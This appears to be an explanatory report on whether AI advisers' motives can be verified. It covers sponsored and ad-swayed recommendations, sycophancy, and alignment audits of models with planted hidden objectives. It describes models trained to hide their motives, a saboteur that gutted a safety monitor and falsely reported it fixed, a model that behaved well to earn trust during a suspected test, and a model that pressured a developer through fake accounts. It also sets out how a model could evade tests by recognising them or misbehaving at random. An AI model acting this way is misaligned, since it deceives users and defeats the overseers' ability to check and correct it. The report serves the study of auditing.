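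The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could be a reduction of about 12 points, or none at all. Even a 12-point reduction would leave most of the chatbot's influence intact. Similarly, people who learn of a human adviser's conflict of interest often discount the advice too little.

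It is less clear that the persuasion harmed anyone. Participants could trade their book for one dollar, and about a third kept it in every version, with no significant differences between versions. Among those whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who wanted to keep their book fell by about 5 percentage points after they learned which books were sponsored. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably as good as the others on average. In a real market, the sponsored product may be the one with the highest profit margin.

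### A drug advertisement before the question

Models can also change their recommendations when nobody tells them to promote anything. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study by Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November. The researchers gave 12 models 33 cases written by physicians, either alone or right after a real, clearly labeled drug ad. The models chose the advertised drug in 35 percent of responses without the ad and 47.6 percent with it. In four cases, models went from never choosing the drug to choosing it every time.

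The ads often shifted recommendations between medically appropriate treatments, and didn't clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. This limits the harm but makes the influence hard to spot, since a doctor who reviewed the answer would find a reasonable treatment. The models explicitly mentioned the ad in only 30 percent of a sample of written responses. The researchers didn't study whether the changed recommendations affected what patients took or paid.

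A label beside an ad warns human readers to discount it, but the ad changed these models' answers even though the label was in their input. Chatbot companies can prevent this by keeping ads out of the text that the answering model receives, as the Mount Sinai team recommends. The team also recommends testing models with and without promotional material.

### What the experiments can't show about real products

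In the sponsorship experiments, researchers wrote the instructions. Wu and colleagues told models about sponsors, and Salvi and colleagues told them to persuade. The results show that a company could give models such instructions and that many would follow them, but not that ChatGPT, Copilot or any travel site steers users this way.

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) argues that nobody can currently measure whether a given travel company's AI agent favours hotels and airlines that pay higher commissions, or by how much. A company can see that its assistant has raised sales, but sales rise whether travellers get better matches or more expensive ones. Liu proposes a test that shows the same traveller the same trip twice, once with a message from an assistant that knows about the commissions and once with a plain list of facts. In a simulation with 143 closely balanced cases, the assistant's message raised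 acceptance by 7.7 percentage points compared with the list. AI models played both the assistant and the traveller, so the figure doesn't predict how real travellers would respond.

An assistant can also steer users through the questions it asks. Suppose headphones A have better sound, headphones B are more comfortable, and both have the same battery life. An assistant that favours B could ask, "Which matters more to you, comfort or battery life?" A buyer who cares most about sound but prefers comfort to battery life will truthfully answer "comfort", and B will look like the better match.

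*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. When one model had instructions to ask such one-sided questions, a second model that knew nothing about the sponsor recommended the sponsored product in 70 percent of 40 cases, up from 40 percent with neutral questions. But when the instructions only mentioned that the company would benefit from a sale, no recommendation changed. In the flight experiment, by contrast, a mild cue was enough. Whether a model acts on a commercial incentive seems to depend a good deal on the task.

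### Asking for a comparison table

Users can sometimes protect themselves with a one-sentence request for a neutral comparison table. When Maier and colleagues had the user ask for the table first, the ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in 1.0 percent of trials, down from 46.9 percent. The rate for the two OpenAI models fell from 53 percent to zero. The table probably works because models in these tests seldom lied about the flights, and it is hard to justify recommending the more expensive ticket when both prices are listed side by side.

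Asking for a table works best when the important differences fit into one and the better option is already on the list. A table of three payday loans may help someone find the cheapest of them but leave out a credit union that might charge much less. A table would also be less useful for choosing between several appropriate drugs, where the right choice depends on judgement. And a user who doesn't suspect a bias has no reason to ask for a table. Maier and colleagues think that better public understanding of AI and price-comparison sites could reduce the problem with flights. For payday lenders, the only remedy they see is training models not to recommend such lenders.

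### Advice that agrees with the user

Some AI advisers tend to agree with whatever the user already thinks, which researchers call sycophancy. A sponsor's influence pushes every user toward the same product, while a sycophantic model may encourage one user to sell a house and another to keep an identical one. Nobody has to pay for this bias, and users may like it, which gives companies a reason not to fix it.

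*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human advisers on a question with no correct answer. Participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. ChatGPT affirmed what the user was doing in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. Human advisers openly challenged it 3 percent of the time, and ChatGPT never did.

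Participants noticed that ChatGPT was more inclined to agree with them than human advisers were, yet they rated it more trustworthy and its advice more convincing. Whether the adviser was ChatGPT or a person, people who felt it agreed with them more also found it less manipulative, so trust is a poor sign that an adviser is independent. The conversations didn't significantly change how much people gave. On average, they chose to give £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

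Sycophantic advice can still do harm where one choice is better than another, because the adviser's agreement carries little information about which is better. If half of users' plans are sound and a model endorses 87 out of 100, at least 37 of the endorsed plans are unsound, so its approval is right at most about 57 percent of the time. Users can reduce the problem by asking which of two options is better without revealing which they prefer, though this doesn't protect them from advice that favors a sponsor.

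The donation experiment also shows why a model's tendencies can be hard to identify. When the researchers asked the model directly how much to donate, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. A tester who asked only the direct question would have concluded that this adviser pushes people to give everything.

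## Can an AI adviser's motives be verified?

One answer can mislead a tester about an AI adviser, but the tester can easily ask thousands more questions, each in a new conversation with no record of the earlier ones. A tester who has the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, can also study the computation behind a recommendation, which nobody can do with a human adviser.

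In other ways, a model is harder to check. The Swiss dentists didn't know that one of their patients was a researcher, but a model may detect that it is being tested. A company can also replace its model overnight, so last month's test results may not apply to the model people use today. A regulator can fine the company but not the model, and a fine changes the model's behaviour only if the company retrains or withdraws it.

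### Finding a planted objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model has objectives that its developers or users didn't intend. The researchers planted a hidden objective in the model themselves, so they knew what the audit should find.

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second AI that imitates how human judges score answers. The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained a version of Claude on documents describing all 52 errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that reward models supposedly scored them highly, so the researchers could be confident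 that the model was pursuing high scores. Observers who see only an agent's behaviour usually can't rule out other explanations for it.

At first the model readily admitted what it was doing, so the researchers also trained it to keep this secret. Four teams then investigated it without knowing how it had acquired its habits. Three teams could search a sample of the training data, and they identified the objective and the 52 errors. The fourth team, which couldn't search the data, failed.

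One researcher on the fastest team found the answer in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into "features" that people can interpret. The researcher used these features to find the training documents about reward models. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text about misbehaving AI worked just as well.

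The tool was more useful for explaining a particular answer. When the model added chocolate to an omelette, a search for similar text found only other recipes, but some of the active features were about errors in reward models. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate. If an auditor could show in the same way that a feature about commissions caused a model to recommend fund A, that would be better evidence of motive than any client of a human adviser can get.

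But a small part of the training data explained everything wrong with the model, an advantage for the teams that auditors of commercial models can't count on. Anthropic also warns against drawing strong conclusions from one experiment with four teams.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flattered users in almost every reply. Others misbehaved only in particular situations. For example, one gave nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally.

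Sheshadri and colleagues taught half of the models their behaviour through example conversations and half through documents describing it, then trained all of them not to confess. The models taught through documents confessed in about 51 percent of tests before this training and about 2 percent after the more effective of two kinds. Asking a model about its motives can therefore work surprisingly well, but not if it has been trained to deny them.

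The investigator was an AI agent that questioned each model at length and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows how often it succeeded with ordinary conversation alone and with some of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues added.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| A helper that gets the model to continue many kinds of text | 58.0% |
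| A helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the start of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools take the model out of its usual role. The model that praised Anthropic's researchers behaved normally with the investigator, but when it had to write a user's message, it often wrote as an Anthropic employee. The investigator could then introduce itself the same way and observe the praise directly.

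The tools helped much less with the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the more effective training against confessing. The average success rate for these models was 22 percent, and no tool did better than ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

The investigator often failed to reach a correct conclusion even when it had good evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for flattery even though the transcript summaries described it directly. The tool meant to make models more honest also made them confess to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. When the investigator had to operate the text-continuation tool without a helper, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of its attempts. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small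 model by late 2026 standards, so a stronger model might make better use of the same evidence.

Even a good audit leaves some doubt about a model that passes. Suppose 5 in 100 models have a hidden motive and an audit never flags the other 95. If the audit finds 58 percent of hidden motives, a model that passes still has a 2.2 percent chance of having one. If it finds only 22 percent, the chance is 3.9 percent, not much below the 5 percent before the audit. A real audit would also flag some models without hidden motives. AuditBench can't measure how often, because every model in it had a hidden behavior.

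### Catching a saboteur

Anthropic uses its existing models to help build new ones, so a model with a motive to harm the company would have many opportunities. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company's usual audit would detect such a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor tested all five, and a human researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs from the results.

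The researcher classified all five correctly and was more than 97 percent confident about the saboteurs. Some of the evidence was blatant. One saboteur was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It removed the monitor's checks for deception and reported that the monitor was fixed.

On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged the other two's worst conversations, but these did not stand out in averages over thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. The human found those two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

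The audit would have been harder if these saboteurs had learned to hide by sabotaging work only in ways that looked like honest mistakes. One did consider hiding. When a supposed manager pressed it to break a security rule, it reasoned that this might be a test and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later, so it refused. The expert in Sobel's theory also behaves well to earn trust, until enough is at stake.

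### Retraining a model to see what it learns quickly

An auditor can also test for a hidden motive without relying on the model to confess or happening to ask the right question. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, build on the idea that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already tends toward it. An auditor who suspected a bias toward fund A could train the model on examples of unjustified recommendations of A and see whether it picked up the habit unusually fast. The auditor adjusts only a small random share of the numbers that training would normally change, usually 3 to 25 percent. If the auditor adjusts them all, any model learns the behaviour, and the difference between biased and unbiased models disappears.

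Kane and colleagues first tested five models that misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The researchers tried ten tricks for drawing out the behaviour but couldn't distinguish these models from well-behaved versions. With limited retraining, they could distinguish all five pairs. They could also distinguish seven AuditBench models from the model those were based on, though they had chosen AuditBench models whose hidden behaviour was fairly clear.

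The researchers then tried the method on a tendency nobody had planted. The downloadable model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run computer code when it cannot run any. After retraining 5 percent of the model's adjustable numbers, the behaviour was 64 percent as strong as after full retraining. Two unrelated behaviours, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, didn't appear after the partial retraining.

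The auditor has to guess the behaviour in advance and be able to retrain the model. The method doesn't reveal when the behaviour would normally appear, and Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it misses a hidden behaviour or finds one that isn't there.

Planted motives let researchers compare auditing methods against a known answer. If a method often misses them, auditors have little reason to rely on it for motives that arise by accident. Success with planted motives is less informative because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, narrow training of this kind changes a small, recognisable part of a model, while an unplanned tendency may be spread more widely and be harder to find. Such a tendency may not be an objective at all. Many of the models that recommended sponsored flights seemed to do so from habit, whatever the commission. An auditor looking for a secret plan could miss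 a habit that costs users just as much.

### Tests that look like real use

An expert who can recognise a test can pass it and misbehave later. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that testing AI agents in simulations works only if they can't tell a simulation from the real world. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses what such tests can achieve when the principal can't punish the agent or restrict its options.

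The principal keeps the agent from knowing whether a task is a test, which also means the agent can't remember how many tests it has taken. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that people can't prove they have forgotten something. A developer, however, can start every conversation with a model from the same state.

Suppose a biased model's only aim is to get a real client to buy fund A when B is better. The developer gives it nine tests, discards it if it recommends A falsely in any of them, and otherwise lets it advise one real client. To the model, all ten conversations look the same. If it always recommends A, it fails the first test. If it never does, it achieves nothing. It does best to recommend A at random with some probability x, which gives it a chance of success of

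x × (1 − x)⁹.

This is highest when x is 1/10. With n tests, the best x is 1/(n + 1).

| Number of tests | Chance of bad advice in each conversation | Chance of passing every test | Chance that the client gets bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 41% | 8% |
| 9 | 10% | 39% | 4% |
| 99 | 1% | 37% | 0.4% |

Nine tests screen out 61 percent of biased models and discipline the rest, which give bad advice only a tenth of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests can make either effect as strong as a principal wants. Discipline is easier if the model also gains from giving honest advice. If honest advice to the real client were worth a tenth as much to the model as bad advice, nine tests would be enough to keep it honest every time.

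Chen and colleagues find that tests can still screen out misaligned agents when the agents can partly tell which tasks are real. In this example, if the model recognised nine tests in ten, the developer would need about 99 tests instead of nine to get the same result.

A model that can tell real use from a test is a more serious problem. Suppose 5 percent of real conversations contain a detail that no test can imitate. The model can mislead only the clients in those conversations, give honest advice everywhere else, and pass any number of tests. Even without such a detail, a model that misleads 1 percent of its clients will mislead 10,000 out of every million.

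It can be hard to tell whether a real model has recognised a test. In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on tests of Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from a greater ability to recognise tests.

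### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can reveal a motive that their behaviour hides. The saboteur that refused to break the security rule acted exactly as an honest model would have, and only its written reasoning, which mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, revealed its motive. Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that models involved in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in computer logs, which made it much easier for people to notice what had happened.

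Incriminating reasoning is strong evidence of a hidden motive, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that a model has none, because the model can leave out an influence on its answer, as most did with the drug advertisement. Newer models can also work out more of their answers without writing down the steps, so their written reasoning is becoming less reliable. If developers reward reasoning that looks innocent, they may remove the incriminating words and leave the motive in place. Rein adds that a model might interfere with the records of its reasoning, and recommends protecting the systems that store and display them as carefully as other critical security systems.

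### Who may look inside

The developer can use all of these methods but also profits if its model passes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that it doesn't know about. (Misalignment means that a model's objectives or tendencies differ from those its developers intended.) One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

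METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They found the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A client might similarly decide that a possibly dishonest adviser is safe to use because the adviser controls only a small account. The client would need to reconsider as the account grew, and the same applies to AI models, whose abilities are growing quickly.

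Jurkovic and colleagues saw Anthropic's internal version of the report but had no access to the company's systems. After reading examples that were left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

That same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can remove certain kinds of confidential information. METR's first assessment under these terms examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence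 METR had found most informative. METR could say what kind of evidence was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement of evidence they can't see.

The auditor's own motives may also need checking. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough, because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic's own criteria require that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic still chooses its auditors, which the Gujarat reform stopped factories from doing.

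Making auditors fully independent wouldn't be enough to verify an AI model's motives either. The Gujarat auditors measured smoke, and a second auditor could check their readings by measuring it again. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model that scores well on an alignment test may only have learned in training how to score well.

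An outside audit can still be useful before anyone publishes a conclusion, because it makes a company recheck its own records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and found three. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it found a fourth case in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

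| Who checks | What they can examine | Why their findings may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, weights, reasoning and logs | It profits if the model passes |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Much of what the company's own risk staff can see | Anthropic chose METR and can remove some of its evidence |
| User | Answers to their own questions | The cause of a bias is usually out of sight |

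Users of a downloadable model can examine or retrain it, if they have the skill and equipment. Users of a commercial chatbot can only reword their questions and compare the answers. They normally can't see the system prompt or the training data, and they may not know whether the company has changed the model since its last audit. They could spend years questioning the AuditBench model that praised only Anthropic's researchers and notice nothing unusual.
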